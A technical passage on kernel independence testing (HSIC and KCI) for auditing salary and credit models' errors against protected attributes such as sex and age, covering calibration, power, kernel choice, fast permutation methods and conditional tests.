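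That agreement does not extend to higher dimensions. Zhang and Zhu reran the design 10,000 times per setting, with up to 20 dimensions. They also tested their own approximation, which matches the skewness of the null distribution as well as its mean and variance. With 100 observations and independent variables, the three tests rejected at these rates, against a target of 5%:

| Dimensions of each variable | Permutation | Gamma | Zhang and Zhu's approximation |
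|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0% | 5.4% | 5.0% |
| 4 | 4.9% | 4.6% | 4.9% |
| 10 | 5.3% | 1.6% | 5.5% |
| 20 | 5.0% | 0.0% | 5.3% |

A test whose false alarm rate falls to zero also loses power. At 45 degrees with 500 observations in 20 dimensions, the gamma version detected the dependence 1.9% of the time and the permutation version 8.8%. In two dimensions, both detected it about 81% of the time. Zhang and Zhu's approximation performed about as well as permutation throughout this design, but in a second simulation, with 30 observations and 50 heavy-tailed dimensions, its false alarm rate reached 7.1%.

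Gretton and colleagues had already seen the same failure with text. They tested whether English paragraphs from the Canadian parliament's records depended on their French translations, using a kernel that compares character strings. With only 10 pairs of paragraphs, the permutation test detected the dependence every time and the gamma test never did. They suspected that the gamma test's variance estimate was far too low because each text was much more similar to itself than to any other, and they recommended permutation for such data.

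Auditing a single residual against sex or age is a low-dimensional problem, so the gamma approximation should usually be adequate. However, its accuracy is not guaranteed, and it saves little time in absolute terms at moderate sample sizes. In Zhang and Zhu's timings for 500 observations in four dimensions, one permutation test with 200 shuffles took 83 seconds and one gamma test took 0.07 seconds. The permutation test is therefore the better choice for a single audit. Neither procedure can calibrate a conditional test without changes.

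### What small groups cost

As one group becomes smaller, the threshold falls along with HSIC, though less steeply, because the weights under independence contain the factor 2p(1 − p) instead of 2p²(1 − p)². Under dependence, n × HSIC is centred near 2np²(1 − p)² MMD². Dividing this by 2p(1 − p) leaves

n p(1 − p) × MMD²

to compare with a weighted sum that involves only the kernel on R. The amount of information in the sample is therefore proportional to n p(1 − p). This product is 0.25n for an even split and 0.0475n when women make up 5% of the workforce, so the second firm needs about 5.3 times as many employees for the same chance of detecting the same difference. The ratio is exact only if the pooled residuals have the same distribution in both firms, but it is close when the difference between the groups is small.

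HSIC has no special weakness here, as the linear kernel on R makes clear. That kernel has a single eigenvalue, the variance of R, and the test rejects at the 5% level when

n p(1 − p) × (difference in average residuals)² / Var(R) > 3.84,

which is the ordinary large-sample test for a difference between two means. Suppose women's true average residual is €600 below men's and the standard deviation of all residuals is €8,000. To detect the gap half the time, the auditor needs:

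| Share of women | Employees needed | Women among them |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2,700 | 1,370 |
| 20% | 4,300 | 850 |
| 10% | 7,600 | 760 |
| 5% | 14,400 | 720 |
| 1% | 69,000 | 690 |

The number of women needed levels off at about 680 as the share of men rises. Since n p(1 − p) equals the number of women times the share of men, it cannot exceed the number of women. A firm with 100 women therefore gives the test at most as much information as an evenly split firm of 400 people, however many men it employs. If the test fails to reject for such a firm, the auditor should report which differences the test could have detected.

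### Choosing a kernel for power

The kernel affects power as well. Xu, Liu and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Representations for Independence Testing*, approximate the power of the test as

Φ( √n × HSIC/σ − q/(√n × σ) ),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function and q is the threshold for n times the unbiased estimate. The first term grows with n and the second shrinks, so in large samples the best kernel is the one with the highest ratio of HSIC to σ. Maximising HSIC alone would ignore how noisy the estimate is. They estimate the ratio on one part of the data, adjust the kernels to increase it, and run a permutation test on the rest. Their most flexible kernels first pass each observation through a neural network and then compare the outputs with a Gaussian kernel.

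Their extreme example shows why the choice of kernel can matter. If two normal variables are independent and the fifteenth decimal digit of one is replaced with that of the other, they become dependent. A test using a Gaussian kernel on the raw values would need an absurd number of observations to detect this, whereas one using a kernel that compares only that digit would detect it at once. In a more realistic simulation, only two coordinates depended on each other and the rest were noise. With four coordinates in total, a test using the median rule detected the dependence given a reasonably large sample, but it performed poorly with 10 or 15. Tests using the learned kernels needed far fewer observations.

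Splitting the data is necessary because a kernel chosen for its high HSIC on a sample tends to give a high HSIC on that same sample even under independence. Trying five bandwidths and reporting the smallest p-value also raises the false alarm rate, which would be 23% instead of 5% if the five tests were independent. The median rule doesn't need a split because it sets the bandwidths for R and A separately, and shuffling leaves them unchanged.

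Splitting also leaves fewer observations for the test. Albert, Laurent and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive test of independence based on HSIC measures*, avoid splitting by combining tests with several bandwidths into one procedure that still controls the Type I error. They proved that it detects smooth departures from independence at nearly the best possible rate, even when their smoothness is unknown. Xu and colleagues compared learned kernels with a test of this kind. In smaller data sets, methods that used all the observations beat some that split the data, while in large data sets the learned kernels did better.

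Adding more kernels doesn't always help. Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *DUAL*, compared two distributions using 20 kernels together and then using random subsets of five, and some of the subsets had more power than the full set. Two strong kernels that respond to the same features of the data add little to each other, so pairing one of them with a slightly weaker kernel that responds to different features can work better. A kernel with almost no power of its own lowers the power of the combination, however different it is. *DUAL* uses the statistic n²UᵀΣ⁻¹U, where U is the vector of HSIC estimates from the different kernels and Σ is the estimated covariance matrix of n × U under independence. Including Σ⁻¹ avoids double-counting kernels whose estimates vary together. The kernels are learned on half of the data and the test is run on the other half.

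For one residual and one binary attribute, several Gaussian bandwidths cover most plausible differences between the two groups, from a shift in the average to a few extreme errors. Learned kernels are more useful when the model outputs a long vector, an image or text.

### Large samples

In a large audit with n = 50,000 employees and B = 999 shuffles, a permutation test takes about Bn², or 2.5 trillion, operations. Domingo-Enrich, Dwivedi and Mackey (2025), in *Cheap Permutation Testing*, reduce this number by shuffling groups of observations. They divide the sample into s bins and pair the bins up. For each shuffle, they toss a coin for every pair to decide whether its two bins exchange their attribute values. Because whole bins move together, the computer can add up the kernel products for the bins once and reuse the totals. The test then takes about n² + Bs² operations. With 128 bins,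 the 999 shuffles add only 16 million operations to the 2.5 billion for HSIC itself.

The test is still a permutation test, so its Type I error remains exact at any sample size. In simulations with two ten-dimensional normal vectors whose matching coordinates had a correlation of 0.047, the test with 128 bins had nearly the same power as the standard test and ran 15 times faster. The method assumes that the order of the observations carries no information, so an auditor should first shuffle a payroll file that is sorted by department or sex.

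Shekhar, Kim and Ramdas (2022) avoid shuffling in *A Permutation-Free Kernel Independence Test*. They split the sample in half, estimate the operator C on each half, and take the inner product of the two estimates. Under independence, the ratio of this product to its estimated standard error tends to a standard normal distribution, so the auditor rejects independence at the 5% level when the ratio exceeds 1.645. The test loses some power, which they put at a factor of √2, and its Type I error is correct only in large samples. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues found their own binned test about as fast and more powerful, so it is the better choice when one full computation of HSIC is feasible.

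When even n² operations are too many, the auditor has to approximate HSIC. *Large-Scale Kernel Methods for Independence Testing* (2016) replaces each kernel with a limited number of features, either random waves (random Fourier features) or similarities to a subsample (the Nyström method). With b features, this takes about nb² operations. The null distribution then has finitely many weights, which the auditor can estimate from small covariance matrices without shuffling. Zhang and Zhu note that these approximations lose some power in small samples, but an auditor doesn't need them there. In Kalinke and Szabó's Nyström version, which uses a subsample of about √n, the number of operations grows as n^1.5, which means tens of millions for 50,000 employees.

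### Significant but small

Faster tests make it practical to audit millions of records, but at that scale almost any model will fail, because no real model is likely to have errors that are exactly independent of sex. In the example with a standard deviation of €8,000, a lender with a million loans split evenly between men and women would detect an average gap of €31 half the time. A p-value of 0.001 may therefore come from a large difference at a small firm or a trivial one at a large bank.

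The auditor therefore needs an effect size, a measure of how strong the dependence is regardless of sample size. For two groups, MMD² is a reasonable choice because it does not depend on the group shares. The auditor should use the unbiased estimate, because the biased one shrinks as n grows even if the model hasn't changed. MMD² has no natural unit, but the auditor can create a reference value by shifting a copy of the men's residuals by €500 and computing MMD² between the original and the copy. If the MMD² between men and women is smaller than this value, the model's errors for the two groups differ by less than a €500 shift would produce, as measured by that kernel. For differences in spread, the auditor can stretch the copy instead of shifting it. The auditor should also report the difference in average residuals between the groups and the ratio of the residuals' standard deviations,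 since readers can judge those directly.

An estimate also needs a margin of error. When dependence is clearly present, the normal distribution described earlier gives an approximate 95% interval for HSIC of the estimate ± 1.96σ/√n. For a binary attribute with known group shares, dividing the endpoints by 2p²(1 − p)² gives an interval for MMD². An auditor who has fixed a tolerance in advance can then check whether the whole interval lies above it. In a large sample, this is more useful than asking whether HSIC is exactly zero. The interval is unreliable when HSIC is close to zero, because σ approaches zero there and the estimate's distribution is closer to the weighted chi-squared sum than to the normal.

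## Testing a model's own errors against a protected attribute

The most direct audit of a model's errors computes HSIC(R, A), where R = Y − Ŷ is the residual and A is the protected attribute, and tests whether the value is larger than chance would produce. The method comes from research on causality and regression diagnostics, where researchers test residuals against a regression's inputs. A fairness auditor tests them against a protected attribute instead, which changes how to run the test and what a rejection means.

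### Origins in causal discovery and diagnostics

Weather stations at higher altitudes record lower average temperatures. To infer from the measurements alone that altitude affects temperature and not the reverse, researchers often assume an additive noise model: the effect is some function of the cause, plus noise that is independent of the cause. If this holds, regressing temperature on altitude leaves residuals that are independent of altitude. Regressing altitude on temperature usually leaves residuals whose spread or shape varies with temperature. (The best-known exception is a linear relationship with normally distributed variables, which fits equally well in both directions.)

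HSIC can show which set of residuals is less dependent on its input. *Distinguishing cause from effect using observational data* (Mooij, Peters and colleagues, 2014) credits Hoyer and co-authors with first using HSIC this way, in 2009. On 100 pairs of real-world variables, the method identified the right causal direction 63% of the time (± 10 percentage points), compared with 50% for guessing.

Peters, Mooij and colleagues (2013) extended the idea to more than two variables in *Causal Discovery with Continuous Additive Noise Models*. Their algorithm regresses each variable on all the others and measures how strongly its residuals depend on them. It places the variable with the least dependent residuals last in the causal order, then repeats the process with the rest. They warn that testing one residual against many variables at once requires very large samples. An audit against one or two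 attributes mostly avoids this problem.

*On Testing Independence and Goodness-of-fit in Linear Models* (Sen and Sen, 2013) uses HSIC to check regressions. Least squares makes the residuals uncorrelated with the predictors even when the model is wrong, so correlation cannot reveal a bad fit. HSIC can detect the dependence that remains when the relationship is curved or the errors have uneven spread. In a well-known model of house prices in 506 Boston census tracts, the residuals visibly vary in spread. The HSIC test gave a p-value of essentially zero, while an older goodness-of-fit test gave one above 0.2.

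HSIC can also replace squared error when fitting a model. Mooij, Janzing and colleagues (2009), in *Regression by dependence minimization and its application to causal inference*, chose the regression function that minimised HSIC between the residuals and the inputs. Greenfeld and Shalit (2020), in *Robust Learning with the Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion*, trained neural networks this way so that they would still work when the mix of inputs changes. In their toy example, the input is 0 for a tiny group and 1 for everyone else, and the outcome equals the input. If the tiny group makes up one person in 20,000, a model that always predicts 1 has a mean squared error of 0.00005, although it is completely wrong about that group. A model that is 0.01 too low for everyone has a mean squared error of 0.0001. The second model therefore has the higher squared error, but it has the lower HSIC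 because its errors are the same for everyone.

Greenfeld and Shalit also derive bounds on how much a model's average loss can rise when the mix of inputs changes. The bounds should contain √HSIC instead of HSIC, because they rely on the largest covariance between functions of norm at most 1 in the two RKHSs, and that covariance can be as large as √HSIC. For the four employees in the earlier example, HSIC is 0.097 but the largest covariance is 0.31.

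Fairness researchers have often applied HSIC to outputs instead of errors. *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* (2025) lists it as a penalty on dependence between Ŷ and the protected attribute, and *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* uses it to test rankings. Unlike those uses, an audit of R requires the outcome Y.

### The audit procedure

For the salary model, an audit of residual independence could go as follows:

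1. Freeze the model, so that the audit applies to one specific version.
2. Collect records of Y, A and the model's inputs for employees whose data played no part in fitting, tuning or choosing the model. Use one record per employee.
3. Compute R = Y − Ŷ for each employee, on a scale fixed in advance.
4. Choose the kernels before looking at the results, such as a Gaussian kernel with the median rule for R and the equality kernel for sex.
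5. Compute HSIC, shuffle A 999 times and calculate the p-value.
6. Report the p-value with an effect size, the group sizes and the overall average error.

The scale used in step 3 can determine whether the test rejects independence. Suppose men earn €50,000 on average and women €45,000, and the model's typical error is 10% of salary for both. In euros, that is about €5,000 for men and €4,500 for women, so the test would reject independence with a large enough sample. If the model predicts the logarithm of salary instead, the errors could have the same distribution for both sexes, so an auditor who is free to choose the scale afterwards can choose the result.

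Step 6 includes the overall average error because HSIC does not measure it. As Greenfeld and Shalit note, adding a constant to every prediction leaves HSIC unchanged, so a model that overpredicts every salary by €10,000 can pass the test.

### Why shuffling is exact on fresh data

Once the model is frozen, its prediction for each employee is a fixed function of that employee's inputs, so each residual depends only on that employee's own record. If the records are independent draws from the same population, so are the pairs (Rᵢ, Aᵢ). This is enough for the permutation test to control the false alarm rate at any sample size, even if the model is inaccurate, nonlinear or misspecified.

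This guarantee doesn't hold in causal discovery, even with fresh data. The null hypothesis there is about the true noise, which researchers can only estimate by fitting a regression. Mooij, Peters and colleagues point out that errors in the fitted function can make the residuals depend on the input even when the true noise does not. They knew of no theory for setting a threshold that allows for this, so they compared the two causal directions instead of testing each one. A fairness auditor doesn't have this problem, because the null hypothesis is about the errors the model actually makes. If a poor fit makes those errors depend on sex, that dependence is a real property of the model.

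The records must be independent. Suppose a payroll file contains five annual records for each of 100 employees, and each employee's error is the same every year. An auditor who shuffles the records individually treats the 100 employees as 500. A test for a difference in average residuals at the 5% level would then give a false alarm about 38% of the time. Shuffling A between people, keeping each person's records together, fixes this when everyone has the same number of records.

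Fresh data can also mislead if the outcome is missing for some people. A lender observes losses only on the loans it granted. Mooij, Peters and colleagues illustrate the general problem with a mechanic who sees only cars that don't start. Among those cars, a working battery makes a broken starter more likely, even if battery and starter faults are unrelated among cars in general. Similarly, if loan officers hold women to a stricter standard using information the model lacks, the women they approve will tend to repay better than the model predicts. R will then depend on A among approved applicants, even if it would not among all applicants.

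### Residuals from the training data

If the auditor computes residuals on the same employees the developer used to fit the model, each residual depends on all of their data. A flexible model that memorises the training salaries has zero residuals, so HSIC is zero and the p-value is 1, whatever errors the model makes on new employees.

Ordinary regression has a subtler version of the problem. If a least-squares model includes an intercept and an indicator for sex, the average training residual is exactly zero for both women and men. Shuffling the sex labels breaks this equality, so the shuffled data sets do not represent what chance would produce in the original. With a linear kernel on R, the test could never reject independence.

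Training residuals can make a model look more precise for the group whose outcomes it predicts less precisely on new data. Suppose a firm fits a separate linear regression with 20 coefficients for each sex, using 100 women and 1,900 men, and the true noise has a standard deviation of €8,000 for both. On the training data, the residuals have a standard deviation of about €7,200 for women and €8,000 for men, because fitting 20 coefficients absorbs a fifth of the noise variance among 100 people but only about 1% among 1,900. On new employees with normally distributed inputs, the errors have a standard deviation of about €9,000 for women and still about €8,000 for men.

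Published examples show that fitted residuals can also cause false alarms. Mooij, Janzing and colleagues simulated 300 observations from a curve with skewed noise that was independent of the input. The HSIC test did not reject independence for the true noise (p = 0.24), but it did for the residuals from least squares (p = 0.0010) and from Gaussian process regression (p = 0.0028). In *Identifying confounders using additive noise models*, Janzing, Peters and colleagues (2012) fitted a curve to two variables with a hidden common cause. The data followed the model exactly, and the fitted curve was closer to them than the true curve was, but two of the three independence tests on its residuals and the estimated cause gave p-values of 0.0001 or less.

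Sen and Sen worked out what happens to the null distribution in linear regression. The weighted chi-squared sum from the previous section gains extra terms from the estimated coefficients, which are correlated with the original ones. Since shuffling does not reproduce these terms, they use a bootstrap that repeats the fitting:

1. Subtract the average from the residuals.
2. Draw n sets of predictors and, separately, n residuals, both with replacement.
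3. Add the drawn residuals to the fitted model's predictions to create artificial outcomes, refit the model and compute new residuals.
4. Compute HSIC between the new residuals and the drawn predictors.

Repeating steps 2 to 4 (1,000 times in their simulations) shows how large HSIC becomes when the errors are independent of the predictors and the model has been fitted to the same data. They proved that the resulting threshold is correct in large samples. With 100 observations and a 5% level, the test rejected true null hypotheses 4% to 6% of the time with two or four predictors, but only 1% of the time with six. *Confidence Sets for Causal Orderings* (2023) criticises the method for resampling the predictors as well as the residuals, instead of holding the predictors fixed. Bootstraps that refit the model also work for time series. *New HSIC-based tests for independence between two stationary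 multivariate time series* (2018) reports very precise thresholds for models of changing variance, but notes that refitting can be slow.

To adapt Sen and Sen's bootstrap to an audit, the auditor would draw each employee's inputs and A together, and the residuals separately. This makes the artificial errors independent of both the inputs and A, whereas the null hypothesis assumes only independence from A. Salary errors often grow with seniority, for example, even if they are unrelated to sex. The auditor would also have to retrain the model hundreds of times, and Sen and Sen's proof covers only linear models. Held-out data is therefore better whenever it is available.

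If data is too scarce to set any aside, the auditor can split it into five parts, train a model on four and test its residuals on the fifth, repeating this until each part has been tested. Rejecting independence when any of the five p-values is at or below 0.01 keeps the overall false alarm rate at or below 5%. However, this tests five slightly different models instead of the deployed one, and each test uses only a fifth of the data.

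### Models that pass

Suppose a firm pays each woman €3,000 less than a man who does the same work. One model predicts actual salaries, including the underpayment, and its errors have the same distribution for both sexes, with a standard deviation of €8,000, so it passes a test of independence between errors and sex. A second model predicts what each woman would earn if she were a man, so it overpredicts women's actual salaries by €3,000 on average. With 400 employees split evenly between the sexes, even a test of average residuals would reject the second model about 96% of the time. Yet if the firm used the second model to set pay, it would end the discrimination, which would continue under the model that passes.

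Equalized odds also accepts a model that reproduces the recorded outcomes exactly, which *Learning Fair Representations for Kernel Models* (2019) counts as an advantage. It is an advantage when Y records something like the actual loss on a loan, but a serious weakness when Y records a decision that may have been discriminatory. No choice of kernel or sample size solves this problem, so the auditor needs other evidence about the outcomes, such as a separate evaluation of the jobs.

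An inaccurate model can pass the test more easily than an accurate one. If a model's residuals have a standard deviation of €8,000, adding independent random noise of the same size to its predictions would double the variance of the residuals. The auditor would then need about twice as many employees to detect a given gap in average residuals between groups. An audit should therefore always report the model's accuracy for each group alongside the p-value.

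Errors can also cancel across salary levels. Suppose a model overpredicts the salaries of highly paid women and low-paid men by €1,000, and underpredicts those of low-paid women and highly paid men by the same amount. If the four groups are the same size, R is independent of A, although the predictions are wrong for all four. An auditor can detect this by testing R against Ŷ and A jointly, with the product of a kernel on each. Greenfeld and Shalit prove that if R is independent of Ŷ and A together, then Y = Ŷ + R has the same distribution in every group once Ŷ is known, which is sufficiency (Y ⊥ A given Ŷ). But the joint test can also reject because errors grow with predicted salary, even if they grow in the same way for both sexes.

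### Accurate models that fail

Suppose a model predicts whether a borrower will default (Y = 1) or repay (Y = 0). Everyone in one group has a true default risk of 0.5, everyone in the other has a true risk of 0.1, and the model predicts these risks exactly. It is calibrated because the share of people who default at each predicted risk equals that risk.

In the first group, R is 0.5 for the half who default and −0.5 for the half who repay. In the second, R is 0.9 for the tenth who default and −0.1 for the rest. R averages zero in both groups, but its standard deviations are 0.5 and 0.3, and the groups share no error value. With groups of equal size and the Gaussian kernel exp(−d²/0.16), whose bandwidth follows the median rule, MMD² is 0.86 and HSIC is 0.107. A test on 50 people would almost always reject independence, even though nobody could predict the risks better.

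This example reflects a general problem with yes-or-no outcomes. If every prediction lies strictly between 0 and 1, a positive residual means that Y = 1 and Ŷ = 1 − R, and a negative one means Y = 0 and Ŷ = −R. The residual therefore determines both the outcome and the prediction. R can be independent of A only if Y and Ŷ are jointly independent of A, which requires equal default rates and equal distributions of predicted risk. No such model can pass if the groups default at different rates. Dividing each residual by its expected standard deviation, √(Ŷ(1 − Ŷ)), doesn't help, because the errors become ±1 in the first group and 3 and −⅓ in the second.

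Testing averages therefore makes more sense for a classifier. A linear kernel on R tests whether the average residual is the same in every group. Pairing it with a product kernel on Ŷ and A tests whether the average is also the same across levels of predicted risk. A model calibrated within each group satisfies both conditions.

Regression has a similar problem when outcomes are noisier in one group. Suppose a salary model predicts the correct average for every combination of inputs, but women's salaries vary more around that average because more women work part-time and the payroll file omits working hours. The errors are then more spread out for women, and the test will reject independence if the sample is large enough. Sen and Sen simulated the same effect with a correct linear model of four predictors, in which the noise variance rose with one predictor from 0.5 at the bottom of its range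 to 5.5 at the top. At the 5% level, their test rejected in 26% of samples of 100 observations and 66% of samples of 200, compared with 4% and 5% when the variance was constant.

Such a rejection is not a Type I error, since R does depend on A, but it does not show that the developer made a mistake. The noise may be unpredictable from any data the firm could reasonably collect. The inputs may describe one group less well, as with the thin credit files that Blattner and Nelson studied, in which case better inputs would help. Or the model may fit that group poorly, in which case more data or a different model would help. HSIC alone cannot distinguish these explanations.

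### Locating the difference

After a rejection, the auditor should first compare the groups' average residuals. *A Convex Framework for Fair Regression* (2017) gives "balanced residuals" as an older term for equality of these averages. *Fair quantile regression* (2019) studies models that predict a chosen quantile of the outcome. It compares their average residuals on test data for A = 0 and A = 1, and shows that leaving A out of such a model does not generally make the model fair.

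HSIC with a linear kernel on R tests all the group averages at once. Shkabrii and colleagues' formula for linear kernels expresses it as a sum of squared covariances, one for each group. The size of each covariance shows how much that group contributes, and its sign shows the direction.

This follow-up tests only averages, so it needs the studentized permutation test of DiCiccio and colleagues. If the borrowers with a risk of 0.5 make up 10% of the sample, an ordinary permutation test of the averages would reject about 19% of the time at the 5% level, even though the average residual is zero in both groups.

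Next, the auditor should compare the groups' residual standard deviations, or their average absolute residuals if a few extreme errors dominate. *Fair Regression* (Agarwal, Dudík and Wu, 2019) proposes bounded group loss, which requires each group's average loss to stay below a fixed limit. With squared error, that loss is the square of the group's average residual plus the variance of its residuals, so the limit constrains both bias and spread. Noise can differ between groups as long as every group stays below the limit, whereas under HSIC any such difference counts as dependence.

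These comparisons distinguish most of the cases above:

| Model | HSIC, Gaussian kernel on R | HSIC, linear kernel on R | Standard deviation of R |
|---|---|---|---|
| predicts salaries that underpay women | zero | zero | equal |
| predicts what women would earn as men | positive | positive | equal |
| calibrated classifier, risks of 0.5 and 0.1 | positive | zero | 0.5 and 0.3 |
| correct average salaries, noisier for women | positive | zero | larger for women |

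To test whether the groups' errors also differ in shape, the auditor can standardise the residuals within each group, by subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, and compute HSIC again. Because these means and standard deviations are estimated from the audit data, the fitted-residual problem applies again and simple shuffling is no longer exact. A bootstrap takes little computation here because it doesn't require retraining the audited model. The auditor pools the standardised residuals, draws new ones for each group with replacement, standardises them again within each group and recomputes HSIC.

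An auditor may also want to know where on the pay scale the errors differ. *Fair Regression for Health Care Spending* (2019) defines a measure that compares the residuals of every pair of people from different groups, weighting each pair by their outcomes. According to the paper, this is impractical for health plans with millions of members. A million people in each group would make a trillion pairs. Splitting employees into a few bands of predicted salary and comparing average residuals by sex within each band is much faster, and it would reveal the €1,000 errors that cancelled out in the total.

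## Conditional tests built from regression residuals

HSIC(R, A) compares the model's errors for all women with its errors for all men. Testing conditional independence (Ŷ ⊥ A given X) requires comparing women and men with the same legitimate features, so shuffling A across the whole firm doesn't give a valid test. If fewer women hold senior grades, shuffling produces data in which sex and grade are unrelated, and the real data will look unusual beside them even if the model treats the sexes alike within every grade. Comparing matched employees is often impossible too, because hardly any two share the same grade, experience and working hours. The auditor can instead use regression to estimate what X predicts, then test what is left over for dependence.

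### From partial correlation to HSIC on residuals

Partial correlation is the simplest test of this kind. The auditor runs a linear regression of Ŷ on X and another of A on X, and correlates the two sets of residuals. With a single legitimate feature, the result equals

(ρ_ŶA − ρ_ŶX ρ_AX) / √((1 − ρ_ŶX²)(1 − ρ_AX²)),

where each ρ is an ordinary correlation. Suppose A is age and X is years of experience. Predicted salary has a correlation of 0.6 with age and 0.75 with experience, and age and experience have a correlation of 0.8. The numerator is 0.6 − 0.75 × 0.8 = 0, so experience accounts for the whole correlation between age and predicted salary. If the three variables are jointly Gaussian, a partial correlation of zero is equivalent to conditional independence, as Shah and Peters (2018) note in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*.

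Other data expose two weaknesses. A linear regression leaves any curved effect of X in both residuals, where it can look like dependence between Ŷ and A. Correlation also misses differences in spread or shape. The auditor can address the first problem with a flexible regression method, such as boosted trees, and the second by replacing correlation with HSIC. Define

U = Ŷ − E[Ŷ | X] and V = A − E[A | X].

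U is the difference between the prediction and the average prediction for employees with the same X, unlike the model residual R. If A is 1 for women and 0 for men, E[A | X] is the probability p(X) that an employee with features X is a woman.

Suppose Ŷ = f(X) + U and A = g(X) + V, where the pair (U, V) is independent of X. Under this additive noise model, testing whether Ŷ and A are conditionally independent given X is equivalent to testing whether U and V are independent, according to Scheidegger, Hörrmann and Bühlmann (2021) in *The Weighted Generalised Covariance Measure*. The equivalence holds because, at any given value of X, Ŷ and A are constants plus U and V, and (U, V) has the same distribution at every value of X. This argument requires the pair (U, V) to be independent of X, which is a stronger condition than U and V each being independent of X.

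A binary attribute violates the condition unless the share of women, p(X), is the same at every value of X. V equals 1 − p(X) for a woman and −p(X) for a man, so its distribution changes whenever p(X) does. This can cause false alarms only if the distribution of U also varies with X. If U has the same distribution at every X and the null hypothesis holds, then U is independent of the pair (X, A), and therefore of V.

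### Shared spread and flipped signs

Suppose half of a firm's employees are junior and half are senior. Women make up 50% of the juniors and 20% of the seniors. Grade is the only legitimate feature, but the model also uses other inputs, so its predictions vary within each grade. Each junior's prediction is €1,000 above or below the junior average, and each senior's is €5,000 above or below the senior average. Above and below are equally likely for both men and women, so the predictions are independent of sex given grade.

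HSIC on the residuals nevertheless detects dependence. V is 0.5 or −0.5 for juniors and 0.8 or −0.2 for seniors, so its value identifies the grade and therefore the magnitude of U. With a large enough sample, the test will almost always reject independence. Testing U against sex itself also gives a false alarm. The women's values of U tend to be smaller in magnitude because 71% of the women are junior, compared with only 38% of the men.

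Shah and Peters give a version with continuous variables. Let Ŷ = X·N₁ and A = X·N₂, where X, N₁ and N₂ are independent standard normal variables. Both Ŷ and A have mean zero at every value of X, so even a perfect regression subtracts nothing, and the residuals are Ŷ and A themselves. These residuals are uncorrelated, but their squares have a correlation of 0.25 because both tend to be large in magnitude when X is.

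Residual HSIC can also miss dependence that cancels across values of X. Suppose X includes an employee's department, either sales or engineering, and the two departments are the same size, each with equal numbers of men and women. The model underpredicts by €1,000 for women in sales and men in engineering, and overpredicts by €1,000 for everyone else. The four combinations of residual R and sex A are equally common, so R and A are independent overall, even though sex determines the residual exactly within each department.

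Regressing R and A on department leaves them unchanged, since both average zero in each department. HSIC on the residuals is therefore zero, and a test at the 5% level rejects 5% of the time however large the firm is. This example also shows why the additive noise model needs the stronger condition that R and A be jointly independent of X. Each is independent of X on its own, but the pair is not, because their product reveals the department.

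### Daudin's characterisation

In 1980 the statistician J. J. Daudin proved that Ŷ and A are conditionally independent given X if and only if

E[f(Ŷ, X) g(A, X)] = 0

for all square-integrable functions f and g that average zero at every value of X. He, Pogodin and colleagues (2025) derive a version that is easier to interpret in *On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice*. Conditional independence holds if and only if

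E[ w(X) × (f(Ŷ) − E[f(Ŷ) | X]) × (g(A) − E[g(A) | X]) ] = 0

for all square-integrable functions f, g and w. At each value of X, the product of the two brackets averages to the conditional covariance of f(Ŷ) and g(A). Under conditional independence, every such covariance is zero. Otherwise, some choice of f and g has a covariance that is positive over some region of X, or negative over some region. Setting w to 1 in that region and 0 elsewhere then gives a nonzero result.

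The formula applies the functions before subtracting the conditional averages, whereas HSIC on residuals subtracts the averages first. In Shah and Peters's example, take f(Ŷ) = Ŷ² and g(A) = A². Given X, each square averages X², so the bracketed terms are X²(N₁² − 1) and X²(N₂² − 1). Their product averages zero at every X, so the false alarm disappears. In the example with flipped signs, the weight w reveals the dependence. With R in place of Ŷ, f(R) = R, g(A) = A and w(X) = s(X), the product is s(X)·R·A, which equals 1 for every employee.

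### The KCI statistic

The kernel-based conditional independence test (KCI) checks all these functions at once, much as HSIC does for ordinary independence. Zhang, Peters and colleagues (2012) introduced it in *Kernel-based Conditional Independence Test and Application in Causal Discovery*. Let k be a kernel on Ŷ with features φ, and l a kernel on A with features ψ. The conditional mean embedding μ_Ŷ(x) = E[φ(Ŷ) | X = x] is the average feature of the predictions for employees with X = x, and μ_A(x) is its counterpart for the attribute. Subtracting these averages residualises the features. A third kernel m, the conditioning kernel, has features ω(X), which take the place of the weights w. The KCI operator is

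C_KCI = E[ (φ(Ŷ) − μ_Ŷ(X)) ⊗ (ψ(A) − μ_A(X)) ⊗ ω(X) ],

and KCI is its squared Hilbert-Schmidt norm. Expanding the norm gives

KCI = E[ k̃ × l̃ × m(X, X′) ],

where k̃ is the inner product of two employees' residualised features of Ŷ, and l̃ is the same for A. HSIC has the same form, with centred kernels in place of residualised ones and no conditioning kernel. With Gaussian kernels on all three variables, KCI is zero only under conditional independence.

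He and colleagues rewrite KCI to show what the conditioning kernel does. Let C(x) be the cross-covariance operator of Ŷ and A among employees with X = x, so that its squared norm is the HSIC in that group. Then

KCI = E[ m(X, X′) × ⟨C(X), C(X′)⟩ ].

If the kernel m is constant, KCI is the squared norm of the average of the operators C(x), so dependence in opposite directions at different values of X cancels. Less of it cancels when m is high only for similar values of X, because KCI then mostly compares each C(x) with its neighbours, which usually point in the same direction.

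In their example, X is standard normal and the conditional correlation between the two variables is sin(X). If A is age and X is a standardised measure of experience, older employees tend to get higher predictions than younger ones with the same experience when X is a little above average, and lower predictions when it is a little below. The covariance averaged over X is zero. With linear kernels on Ŷ and A, a noise variance of 1 and a Gaussian conditioning kernel, their formula gives a KCI of 0.022 for a bandwidth of 0.1, 0.101 for a bandwidth of 1 and 0.004 for a bandwidth of 10. Hardly any pairs of employees count as similar under the narrow kernel, and the positive and negative covariances cancel under the wide one. The right bandwidth depends on how quickly the dependence changes with X. A bandwidth that works well for predicting salary from experience may therefore be a poor choice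 for the conditioning kernel, although earlier implementations used the same kernel for both.

### When X takes few values

If X is the grade alone and m is the equality kernel, only pairs of employees in the same grade count. KCI then reduces to

KCI = Σ q_g² HSIC_g,

where q_g is the share of employees in grade g, and HSIC_g is the HSIC between Ŷ and A within that grade. No regression model is necessary, because the conditional mean embeddings are just the average features in each grade. In the first example above, HSIC_g is zero in both grades, so there is no false alarm. In the second, with departments instead of grades and linear kernels on R and A, HSIC_g is 1 in each department, and KCI is ¼ + ¼ = ½. A constant conditioning kernel would give zero.

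As with ethnic groups, the squared shares give small grades very little weight. Setting m to 1/q_g instead of 1 for pairs within grade g makes each grade's weight equal to its share. A grade with few women still contributes little, and one that employs only men contributes nothing, so it helps to report the MMD² between men's and women's predictions in each grade alongside the total.

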